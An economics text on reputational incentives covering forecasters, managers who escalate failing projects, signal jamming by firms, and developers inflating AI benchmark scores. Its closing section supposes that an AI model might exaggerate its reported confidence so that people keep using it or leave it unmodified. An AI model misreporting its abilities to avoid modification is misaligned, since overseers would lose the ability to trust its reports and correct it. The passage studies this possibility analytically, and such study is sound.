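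Forecasters may also exaggerate for psychological reasons. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus underreacts to the average news forecasters receive. They attribute the overreaction to how people form beliefs rather than to strategy. Eva and Winkler are more sceptical of such findings. They show that many of the regressions used to predict forecasters' errors work poorly on new data, so forecasters could not have used them to do better at the time.

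Anonymous surveys should help separate strategy from psychology. A forecaster whose name never appears can't gain publicity or lose her reputation, but if she is overconfident, her anonymous forecasts will be too. The best-known anonymous survey in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The bank gives each forecaster a code number, so researchers can follow individuals without knowing who they are.

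Marinovic and colleagues found that anonymous forecasts were even more spread out than the named forecasts in *Business Week*. We would expect the opposite if forecasters exaggerated only for publicity. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study by Stark, which concluded that forecasters in the anonymous survey face incentives similar to those in named surveys.

This is some evidence against publicity being the whole explanation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the surveys have different members, who may differ in how much they know, and the spread of forecasts does not by itself prove exaggeration or herding. Second, people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. They have little reason to produce a second set, and some may worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference. An anonymous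 forecast may therefore contain the same distortions as a public one.

A stronger test would compare the anonymous forecasts of Philadelphia panel members with the same people's public forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues note that this may now be possible, because researchers can find out who the members are.

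## Managers who keep failing projects alive

A manager who stops a failing project shows everyone that she chose badly. If she says nothing and carries on, the project may still succeed by luck. Continuing can therefore be a sensible way for her to protect her reputation at her firm's expense. Psychologists call continued investment after bad news "escalation of commitment" and usually treat it as an error of judgement.

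### Why stopping is no better than failing

Suppose able managers pick good projects 80% of the time and other managers 40% of the time, and the market thinks a manager is equally likely to be either type. Good projects always succeed, and bad ones succeed 30% of the time. Finishing a project costs $10 million and success brings in $20 million, so the firm gains $10 million by finishing a good project and loses $4 million on average by finishing a bad one.

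Soon after the start, the manager privately learns that her project is bad. If she stops it, the market infers that it was bad. Able managers pick bad projects 20% of the time and other managers do so 60% of the time, so the market now puts the chance that she is able at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

If everyone continues, failure also reveals that the project was bad and gives the manager the same rating of 0.25. Success could come from either skill or luck, so it raises her rating to about 0.60. With a 30% chance of success, her expected rating is 0.35, and continuing never hurts her reputation, however much it costs the firm.

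She would be even more tempted to continue if the market trusted managers to stop bad projects. Success would then seem to prove that the project was good, which would raise her rating to 0.67, and her expected rating from continuing would be 0.375. So if managers care only about their reputations, the market can't rely on them to stop bad projects.

All of this requires the bad news to be private. If the market had heard it too, her rating would already be 0.25 and would stay there even if the project succeeded, because a bad project is no more likely to succeed under an able manager than under any other.

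Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut gave a reputational explanation of escalation in 1989. They argued, according to the summary in *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2013), that selling off an investment amounts to admitting a mistake. Boot (1992), in *Why Hang on to Losers*, applied the idea to companies that own businesses they should sell. In the model, everyone sees what the managers buy and sell, but only the managers see the signals about how their investments will turn out, and in equilibrium they sell too little. An outsider can profit by taking over the company and selling what the managers kept. Boot found that the threat of such a takeover is credible only for companies whose assets are moderately specialised.

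*The Culture of Overconfidence*, by Bhaskar and Thomas, gives a different reason to continue. A leader may carry on to reveal what she knows, rather than to hide it like the manager in the example. If finishing a project tests her private information better than abandoning it, she will lean towards finishing. The bias is stronger if others think she is overconfident, even when they are wrong.

Elections can make persistence more attractive. Suppose a government has adopted a bad policy, with the same probabilities as before, and voters will re-elect it only if they rate it above a challenger at 0.50. Scrapping the policy means certain defeat, while keeping it gives a 30% chance of success and re-election, so the government is gambling for resurrection. *Policy Gambles*, by Majumdar and Mukand, shows that governments concerned about their reputation may keep policies that have failed, and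 may also try new ones that they and the voters know are unlikely to work. For example, a government rated at 0.45 will lose if it does nothing. If a successful new policy would raise its rating to 0.55, the government has a reason to try one even if the policy costs more than it is worth.

### Newcomers overreact and veterans underreact

Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model explains why managers act boldly when young, to show that they have precise information, and later resist changing course. Each manager receives every year a new private signal about how much to invest in a project. She knows how accurate her signals are, but the market doesn't, and it judges her by the investments it sees.

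Suppose the best amount to invest varies around a known average with a variance of 1, and signals have a precision of 4 for able managers and 0.5 for others. If all managers follow the updating rule honestly, their investments have the following standard deviations.

| Decision | Able managers | Other managers |
|---|---|---|
| First year: distance from the known average | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Second year: change from the first | 0.30 | 0.41 |
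| Third year: change from the second | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Able managers make bolder first decisions because they have good reason to trust their information, and smaller changes afterwards because those decisions were mostly right. A newcomer who wants to look able therefore overreacts to her first information. A veteran underreacts to new information, because a large change would suggest that her earlier information was poor. Continuing a project after very bad news is an extreme case of this underreaction.

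Young fund managers are cautious, which doesn't fit the theory's prediction that young managers will be bold. The theory's explanation for why veterans persist with old projects is hard to separate from other explanations, because a veteran has usually also spent the most on those projects and likes them best.

### Drug trials at small and large firms

Cancer drugs offer a useful test because companies must decide several times whether to continue, and outsiders can see how each drug turned out. Phase I trials check safety, usually on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials may involve thousands. One estimate for the 1980s and 1990s put the average cost at about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III.

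Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on patients between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which they defined as those with revenues of $30 million or less. Early-stage companies typically had one or two drugs in development and none on the market. The table also divides them by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

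| Company | Drugs entering Phase II within two years | Of these, entering Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Early-stage, less cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

Early-stage companies took more drugs into Phase II than mature companies did, and those drugs did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at mature companies. The rate was lowest, at 4%, for early-stage companies with more cash.

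Guedj and Scharfstein found that small companies' drugs were no more novel than those of mature companies and aimed at similar markets, and that the seven they eventually launched earned less. Larger rewards for success therefore probably don't explain why small companies backed long shots. Large companies may also run complex trials better because they have more experience, but that doesn't explain why small companies with cash did so much worse than small companies without it. Those two groups may have differed in other ways, though.

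The managers of a one-drug company have staked their reputations on that drug, while senior managers at a large company choose among many drugs and can drop one without much embarrassment. The results therefore fit the reputational theory, but Guedj and Scharfstein prefer another explanation, which is that managers who abandon their only drug lose the value of skills specific to it, and perhaps the company as well. They add that managers may be too optimistic.

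Two details favour their explanation. First, they found the trials through published conference abstracts, so outsiders could see at least some of the early results. Second, more than 60% of the early-stage companies' drugs had a larger company as a partner. A partner should have made bad news harder to hide, but the partnered drugs moved into Phase II about as often as the rest. Neither detail is decisive, because early results are hard to interpret and managers may have known more than the abstracts disclosed.

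### What new chief executives sell

A manager may keep a bad project going to protect her own reputation, but her successor doesn't have that reason to continue it. In the example, stopping the project would lower the market's opinion of the manager who chose it, while the market's opinion of the successor would stay at 0.50.

*CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that companies were more likely to sell a recent acquisition at a loss, or to sell one the press considered unprofitable, when the chief executive changed. The increase was about the same after apparent retirements at 65 as after resignations. The retirements matter because a board that dismisses a chief executive may want a new strategy anyway, whereas a retirement at 65 probably has little to do with one bad acquisition. However, only ten of the acquisitions in the study were sold after a change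 of chief executive.

Pan and colleagues used a much larger sample of 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. The share of companies selling or discontinuing operations fell from 21% in the year after a new chief executive arrived to 14% by the eighth year. To find out which operations chief executives were getting rid of, Pan and colleagues tracked individual business units and recorded which chief executive had set up each one.

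About 10% of units disappeared each year. After the chief executive who had set up a unit left, the yearly chance that it would disappear rose by about 7 percentage points more for units in the least profitable tenth than for other units. The departure had no clear effect on those other units. The comparison controls for industry-wide shocks in each year, and the pattern also appeared when the chief executive had retired, fallen ill or died.

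New chief executives could be selling businesses to look decisive, as newcomers do in Prendergast and Stole's model. This is less likely because the sales are concentrated among the worst units, though evidence on how those units did under their new owners would be a better test. New chief executives might also sell because their skills suit different businesses. Pan and colleagues doubt this because they found similar cutbacks at companies with a single line of business, including those whose new chief executive came from the same company or industry.

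When the old chief executive stayed on as chairman, his successor was about a quarter less likely to drop the worst units in the first three years. The old chief executive may have been protecting his reputation, but he may also have believed in the units or persuaded his successor that they would recover.

### Bad loans and the next loan officer

Banks face the same problem when a borrower gets into trouble, because lending more can postpone having to admit a loss. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks set aside more money for bad loans, and wrote more of them off, after their senior executives changed.

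In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank that routinely moved loan officers to different borrowers. When an officer expected to hand over a borrower soon, his reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, and the bank's lending decisions followed the reports more closely. Hertzberg and his co-authors explain that an officer's career prospects suffered less if he reported bad news himself than if his successor exposed it.

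This is better evidence for the reputational theory than what successors do. The officer was still responsible for the same borrower and had the same past decisions to defend, but someone else was now more likely to find out soon. An officer who held on out of attachment to the loan, or a dislike of writing off money already lent, would have had no obvious reason to become franker.

### Telling the explanations apart

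Continuing may also be the right decision. In the example, finishing the bad project loses $4 million on average. But if the firm could learn whether the project would succeed by spending the first $1 million, it would spend the other $9 million only in the 30% of cases where success was certain, and would gain 0.3 × (20 − 9) − 1 = $2.3 million on average. Economists call the gain from waiting to learn more "option value". An outsider can't tell a manager who spends the $1 million for this reason from one who is hiding a mistake.

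The four explanations make different predictions about what would happen if one thing changed and the project's prospects stayed the same.

| Reason for continuing | The market learns the bad news | A new manager takes over | More money has already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Stops | Stops | No change |
| Sunk-cost psychology | Continues | More likely to stop | Less likely to stop |
| Private benefits | Continues | Depends on whether she gets them too | No change |
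| Option value | Continues | Continues | No change |

The first column is the most useful for isolating reputation. A change of manager can provide evidence against the option-value explanation, but a new manager may lack her predecessor's guilt about wasted money and fondness for the project as well as his reputational stake in it. The cleanest test therefore keeps the manager and the project the same and changes only what the people evaluating the manager know.

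Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) report similar experiments in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*. Whether one side knew more than the other was a key factor in when subjects escalated, as the reputational theory predicts.

The third column isolates sunk-cost psychology, the tendency to let money already spent affect a decision. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) tests it with company takeovers paid for in a fixed number of the buyer's shares. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 10 million shares worth $10 each. If a general rise in the stock market lifts its share price to $10.85 before the deal closes, the takeover costs $108.5 million instead of $100 million, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the business being bought.

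Guenzel compared 279 acquisitions that buyers later sold with similar ones they kept. A rise in an acquisition's cost due only to market movements made buyers 8–9% less likely to sell the business in a given year. Market movements after closing had no effect, nor did movements before closing when the contract fixed the price in dollars.

In the example, stopping gives the manager a rating of 0.25 however much the project has cost, so simple reputational models don't predict this effect. A board might still think worse of a chief executive for an expensive mistake than for a cheap one. If so, the effect should be strongest among younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead of them, but Guenzel found no sign of this. The effect was 30–50% smaller once the chief executive who had made the acquisition left, which fits a personal reluctance to write off the money. The rest may have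 remained because others who had supported the deal were still there.

Laboratory evidence on sunk costs is mixed. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias toward continuing when they asked people about hypothetical investments. But when people's own earnings were at stake, a larger initial investment made them less likely to continue.

Sunk-cost bias and concern for reputation can also work together. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers as more competent if they continued after an earlier investment than if they stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who is free of sunk-cost bias may therefore continue because the people judging her have it, even if they know everything she knows. So escalation that continues after the bad news comes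 out may still reflect concern for reputation, although escalation that ends at that point is good evidence for the reputational theory.

The field evidence suggests that managers keep failing projects alive for several reasons. Loan officers' reports are the clearest evidence of reputational motives, while takeover costs suggest psychological ones. Private benefits explain the drug trial evidence at least as well as reputation does. Business sales by new chief executives mainly show that many companies hold on to bad businesses for reasons connected with the person in charge.

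### Rotation, rewards and other remedies

Pan and colleagues suggest that regularly changing managers may be valuable, partly because new managers correct mistakes that their predecessors wouldn't admit. Rotation can also make people more honest before they leave, as it did at the bank, but this depends on when others judge them. If the manager in the example knows that her successor will soon expose the bad project, she gains nothing by hiding it. But if the market sets her next salary while the project is still running, continuing gives her a rating of 0.50 instead of 0.25, which is a larger gain than she would get by staying to the end.

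*Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) presents a model in which chief executives have a reason to keep failing investments going and leave before the results become public. A firm that rotates its managers should therefore delay part of their reward until their successors have reviewed their projects. Rotation also has a drawback, since a new manager has to learn what the old one already knew.

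Paying managers to stop works in the example if the payment is large enough. If each 0.1 of reputation is worth $100,000 to the manager in later pay, a bonus of slightly more than $125,000 for stopping would outweigh what she could gain by continuing, even when the market expects her to stop. It would save the firm $4 million on average. The bonus wouldn't tempt her to abandon a good project, because that would lower her rating from 0.67 to 0.25 and lose her about $417,000 in later pay. But it might tempt her to start more projects than she should, since she would earn a bonus for stopping the bad ones.

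A golden parachute, a generous payment to a manager who loses their job, can have a similar effect. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models companies in declining industries, where managers of firms with too little debt always close them too late unless someone takes over. Golden parachutes may bring the closure forward. A takeover by a financial raider leads to closure at the right time, while a hostile takeover by another company may come too early.

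Firms can also make bad news harder to hide, for example by having someone outside the project review its results. This removes the reputational gain from continuing, without the firm having to pay a bonus, but it won't help if the reviewers think less of people who give up. Limiting a project's cash works whatever the manager's motive, because she has to persuade someone else to pay for the next stage. The early-stage drug companies with less cash were more selective, but a tight budget can also end projects that deserve to continue.

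## Competing firms and inflated claims about AI capability

A manager who keeps a failing project alive hides bad news about her own work. A firm may also want to stop a newcomer from learning that its own prospects are good, as the established firm does in Fudenberg and Tirole's price war.

Suppose the newcomer's prospects have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and it leaves the market if it estimates them to be below 0. Its first-year profit equals its prospects plus luck, which also has a variance of 1. A secret price cut lowers that profit by 1.

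| Price the newcomer expects | Price the established firm charges | Chance that the newcomer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 8% |
| Normal | Cut | 24% |
| Cut | Cut | 8% |
| Cut | Normal | 2% |

If the newcomer's departure is worth 20 to the established firm and a price cut costs 1, the established firm gains by cutting its price whether or not the newcomer expects it. An unexpected cut raises the chance of departure by 16 percentage points, which is worth about 3.2. An expected cut raises it by 6 points compared with not cutting, which is worth about 1.2. The newcomer therefore expects the cut, adds 1 back to its profit and leaves exactly as often as it would have without a price war. The established firm still spends 1 on the cut because, if it didn't, the newcomer would add 1 to a profit that hadn't been reduced and become too optimistic.

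Real newcomers may not correct for jamming so well. In a laboratory experiment, *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* found more jamming when players had more reason to care about the future, as the theory predicts. But newcomers mistakenly stayed out of the market when the established firm had not jammed.

The American Tobacco Company, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911, apparently used secrecy in a similar way. According to *Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy*, it bought competitors, kept their names, denied controlling them and used some of them to start price wars. A targeted firm would probably blame its falling profits on lasting competition, which would make it cheaper to buy.

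A rival can correct its estimate only if it knows the size of the cut. In Rasmusen's model, the established firm can hold its profit down to hide a large market. Take the costs and revenues of the earlier example, but suppose only a quarter of markets are small. The rival would always enter if the firm hid every large market, but if the firm never hid one, the rival would take a low profit as a sign of a small market, and the firm would then gain by hiding. In one equilibrium, the firm hides a third of large markets. Half of all low profits then come from large markets, and the rival enters after a quarter of low profits. As a result, it sometimes stays out of a large market where it would have made money and sometimes enters a small one at a loss.

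### Tuning a model to the test

People who choose between AI models have the same difficulty, because they can't tell which developers have inflated their results. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer can raise a model's score by making it more capable in general or by tuning it to the test, for example by training it on tasks with the same format. Tuning need not involve cheating, because a developer can do it without seeing the actual test questions. Training on those questions is called contamination.

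Let $a$ be a model's capability, $t$ the effect of tuning and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The score is

$$s = a + t + \varepsilon.$$

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a score is true quality plus an error that includes any systematic bias.

This is Holmström's formula with tuning in place of effort. Suppose capability and noise each have a variance of 1, a unit of perceived capability is worth 1 to the developer, and tuning by $t$ costs $t^2/2$. Buyers raise their estimate by half a point for each extra point of score, so every developer tunes by 0.5. Buyers expect this and subtract 0.5 from every score. The rankings are the same as if nobody had tuned, but each developer has spent 0.125. Tuning of this kind benefits nobody, unlike the effort of Holmström's manager, which produced something.

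*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, treats contamination (training on benchmark test data) as a game in which a developer gains only by doing more of it than its rivals. Depending on the costs, either no developer contaminates or all do so equally. *Gaperon* also warns that contamination may make models somewhat worse at other things.

Now suppose developers tune by different amounts that buyers can't see. If tuning also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to capability, the weight a buyer should put on the score falls from 1/2 to

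$$\frac{1}{1+1+1}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The chance that the higher-scoring of two models is the more capable one falls from 75% to 70%. Honest developers also suffer. If two models are equally capable but one has 2 points of tuning and the other has none, buyers will on average rate the honest developer's model two thirds of a point lower.

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik called this problem "muddled information". In their model, people differ in the trait that observers want to measure and in how easily they can game the measure. When the stakes rise, a signal reveals more about who is good at gaming and less about the trait. In the benchmark example, if higher rewards led every developer to double its tuning, the variance of tuning would rise to 4 and the proper weight on the score would fall to 1/6. The higher-scoring model would then be the better one only 63% of the time. As buyers rely less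 on the score, developers have less reason to tune, which limits how much information the score loses.

Competition for first place can also prevent developers from settling on any amount of tuning. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, prove that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium in which each developer chooses a definite amount of tuning. Suppose model A would score 70 and model B 69 without tuning, first place is worth 10, and each point of tuning costs 1. If neither developer tunes, B's developer will add slightly more than a point to take the lead. A's developer could add 9 points to make overtaking cost more than first place is worth. B's developer would then stop tuning, so A's would no longer need the 9 points. But if A's developer stopped tuning too, B's would start again.

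*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares benchmarks that combine many tasks to elections in which the tasks vote on the models, and examines how many tasks a developer must train on to win. For example, if a benchmark ranks models by the number of tasks they win, a model that trails six tasks to four can take the lead by winning two more.

### Publishing the luckiest result

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. If the versions are equally capable, the best score will be too high on average by about 0.6 standard deviations with two versions, 1.5 with ten and 2.0 with 27.

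Choosing between versions is a normal part of development, and the versions usually differ in capability. If their true capabilities vary as much as the noise in their scores, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score of ten will be about 2.2 points above average, with half of that advantage due to real capability and half to luck.

A buyer who knows how many versions the developer tried can correct for the luck. If every developer tried ten equally variable versions, the rankings would be at least as reliable as if each had tried one. As with tuning, the problem comes from differences that buyers can't see.

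The effect also depends on how noisy the test is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated the gain from publishing the best of 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests. The estimated gain was 45 points with about 160 votes per model and 10 points with about 3,500, which was typical for a newly launched model.

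Extra votes help much less if an AI model judges the answers under one fixed set-up, because each version can benefit from the quirks of that judge and its instructions. The estimated gain was still 41 points at the higher number of votes.

Even 10 points can matter when models are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model was winning only 58% of its contests with the twentieth-placed model. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 per place, so 10 points would typically move a model up three or four places.

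### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want.

Meta tested 27 private model versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. The researchers scraped only a sample of contests, so the true numbers may be higher.

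To see how much luck could matter, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 would gain about 22 points by chance. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest larger gains, but one passage gives about 100 points for ten versions and another gives about 50 for twenty, which can't both be right for the same simulation. Some of the simulated gain also comes from picking versions that are actually better.

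Singh and colleagues also found that the site gave developers unequal amounts of data. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of the total, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. Developers can use this data to tune their models. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

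Several employees of Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, helped write the study and disclosed their affiliation. The leaderboard's operators disputed the study's conclusions, replying that any developer could submit models for testing and that it was not unfair to one developer if another chose to submit more.

This would be a good answer if every developer had known about private testing and used it to a similar extent. Testing would then have been like equal tuning, which takes effort but leaves the rankings unchanged. The answer is less convincing if one company tested 27 versions and others didn't know they could test any. Even if every developer had the same opportunity to test, buyers couldn't tell from that how many attempts produced a particular score.

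### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

After its private tests, Meta released a model that took second place on the leaderboard, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The model that developers could download was different. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Meta's materials described the leaderboard model as an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation. Researchers noticed that it gave longer answers with more emojis than the public version.

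*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also reports an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The Llama 4 episode combined tuning with selective disclosure. Meta prepared a version that voters would like, and it could choose which of many private results to publish. Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, but someone who looked only at the ranking could easily have thought it applied to the public model. The tests may well have measured each version correctly, but no single publicly available model had produced all the results.

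The dispute over FrontierMath was about whether OpenAI could have trained on the benchmark's problems. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI used it to advertise its new o3 model in December 2024, and people learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership private until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

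Branford and Kraft say that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They do not show that OpenAI broke its promise, and a high score alone could not show it. But a buyer who learns that a developer may have had access to the problems has reason to put less weight on its score. If OpenAI kept its promise, the secrecy also harmed its own reputation, because it could no longer get full credit for a good result.

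### Signs of inflation across many models

Researchers can look for widespread tuning by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with those they ignore. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put models and benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If tuning inflates scores on the advertised benchmarks, models should look more capable on those than on others.

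Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capability on nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and on ten that none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals two or three months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the p-values averaged 0.22), so the difference was not statistically significant.

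This is evidence against very large inflation on reported benchmarks in general, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest amount. The fact that a developer once reported a benchmark is also only weak evidence that anyone tuned for it. If every developer had tuned equally for a benchmark, the method would have treated the benchmark as easier and missed the tuning. Unequal tuning would distort the rankings more, but the method is more likely to detect it.

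Ho and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They took this as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different things. Such specialisation may be an advantage for buyers who want help with coding, but they can't use benchmark scores alone to distinguish it from tuning that would be useless in practice.

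*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), a study of competition on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), has a similar limitation. It followed 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 and found that developers improved most in categories where they lagged. When a developer released a new leading model, an extra 10 points behind the best rival in a category was associated with about 4.8 points of extra improvement there. The estimate accounts for the tendency of unluckily low ratings to be followed by higher ones.

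This is what we would expect from developers who respond to the leaderboard, but we can't tell from it whether they responded with better models or more tuning, because either would win more votes. Raman and colleagues also say their results don't show that evaluation caused the improvement.

Their study does show why small distortions matter more now. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-placed model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Score inflation that once would have left a model's rank unchanged can now move it past several rivals.

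Models can attract use without ranking first, though. Raman and colleagues matched the ratings with data from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of use, and use spread across more developers over time. If developers gain gradually from a higher win rate, instead of only from overtaking a rival, competition can settle into an equilibrium. Raman and colleagues show that this happens when the returns to further investment fall quickly enough.

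### When the claim itself is false

A company can raise its published score by tuning the model or by choosing which results to disclose, and the score may be accurate in either case. It can also lie about what its product does. Economists call such a claim cheap talk if no one punishes the lie. A false claim that would earn $5 million loses money on average if the chance of a $20 million penalty is more than one in four.

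American regulators have mainly acted against claims of this last kind. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. According to the Commission, Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in AI systems that helped choose investments when it had no such capability.

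Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a 2025 case, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, said that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. It also said that the detector relied on a model trained to classify academic writing. A company can thus make a false claim by advertising a good result on a narrow benchmark as if it applied generally.

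The Workado order required the company to have evidence for future claims about accuracy. Such a rule discourages invented figures, but it is harder to apply when a company reports only the best of 27 genuine scores. American law covers advertisements that mislead by omission, but a regulator would still have to show what buyers took the score to mean and why the unreported attempts mattered to them.

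### Which checks restore information

Different checks remove different errors. Suppose again that capability, tuning and noise each have a variance of 1, and that a developer runs the same model ten times, with the same tuning but new noise each time. The table shows how much weight buyers should put on a score, or on the average if they see all ten.

| What buyers see | Weight |
|---|---|
| One score | 0.33 |
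| All ten scores | 0.48 |
| One score on a test that nobody could tune to | 0.50 |
| All ten scores on such a test | 0.91 |

When every run is disclosed, repeated testing that would have misled buyers gives them useful information. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish all private results and limit how many versions each developer can test at once, for example to three. An evaluator could also ignore the private votes and rate the released model only on votes cast after its release, so that a version that was lucky in private testing would have no advantage.

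Even with publication, a developer can openly release several copies of a model and benefit from whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before seeing the votes. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking of two models, both receive the lower of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two identical models. If the one it ranked first scores 1052 and the other scores 1069, both get 1052, so the developer gains nothing from the extra copy. Hays and colleagues prove that when there are many votes, developers can gain little from copies under this rule. In simulations based on Arena data, the rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers ranked some of their own models wrongly.

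Adding copies of other models to a leaderboard can also change a model's ranking, because it then faces different opponents. For each competitor, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model most helped that competitor's ranking. Most competitors rose one to seven places, but one rose from nineteenth to fourth. Hays and colleagues found that new opponents matter little when there are many votes and a single measure of quality determines each model's chance of winning. In practice, a model may do especially well against certain opponents, which would give its developer a reason to want more of them on the leaderboard.

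Held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen, prevent memorisation. But tuning a model on similar questions may still raise its score. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on a separate test of the same kind, and only testing on different tasks revealed how narrow the improvement was. A useful held-out test should therefore also vary the format and type of task.

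The evaluator can also do the tuning. Under a method called tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's tasks before scoring it, so the easy gains have already been made. In the example with models A and B, if each further point then cost a developer 12, overtaking by a point would cost more than the prize of 10, so neither developer would tune and A would stay ahead.

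Chen and colleagues prove that this method can produce a unique equilibrium in which no developer tunes and the ranking follows capability. In their case study of one benchmark, the evaluator needed 3,000 training steps per model. A developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Earlier work also found that the method made rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

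The proof assumes that one number describes each model's capability on the benchmark. The evaluator must also be able to train every model, which developers of closed models may not allow. The result describes models after extra training, so it may not be the best guide for someone who plans to use a model without that training.

Independent evaluators can test every model under the same conditions, so developers can't choose a favourable set-up. The Workado case shows how much outside testing can reveal. But an evaluator can depend on the companies it judges, as stock analysts did when their employers underwrote the shares they covered. Epoch AI accepted OpenAI's money for FrontierMath. It also led the Rosetta Stone study, which Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote, and which included data on Google's models. Buyers need to know about such ties to judge how much to rely on the results, even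 though neither tie proves that the results were biased.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that even a good fixed benchmark becomes less informative as models improve, so evaluators must keep adding harder questions that only a few experts can write. Someone has to pay those experts, and for FrontierMath it was a developer whose own models would be tested on the questions.

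## AI agents that report their own confidence

A buyer who distrusts benchmark scores can ask an AI system how likely it is to succeed at a particular task. The answer is useful only if nothing pushes the system to exaggerate. A human contractor has an obvious reason to exaggerate, since looking competent brings more work. An AI system earns no wages, so it is less clear what would lead it to exaggerate.

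A model may plan ahead, predicting that a good impression now will lead people to use it more or leave it unmodified, and choose its reports accordingly. This possibility is the closest to Holmström's manager. To show that a model does this, a researcher would have to change only how the current impression affects the model's future, and find that its reports change too.

Training could produce the same behaviour without any planning. If graders give higher marks to answers that look competent, training makes such answers more common. The model's behaviour should then follow what graders reward, perhaps more closely as training goes on.

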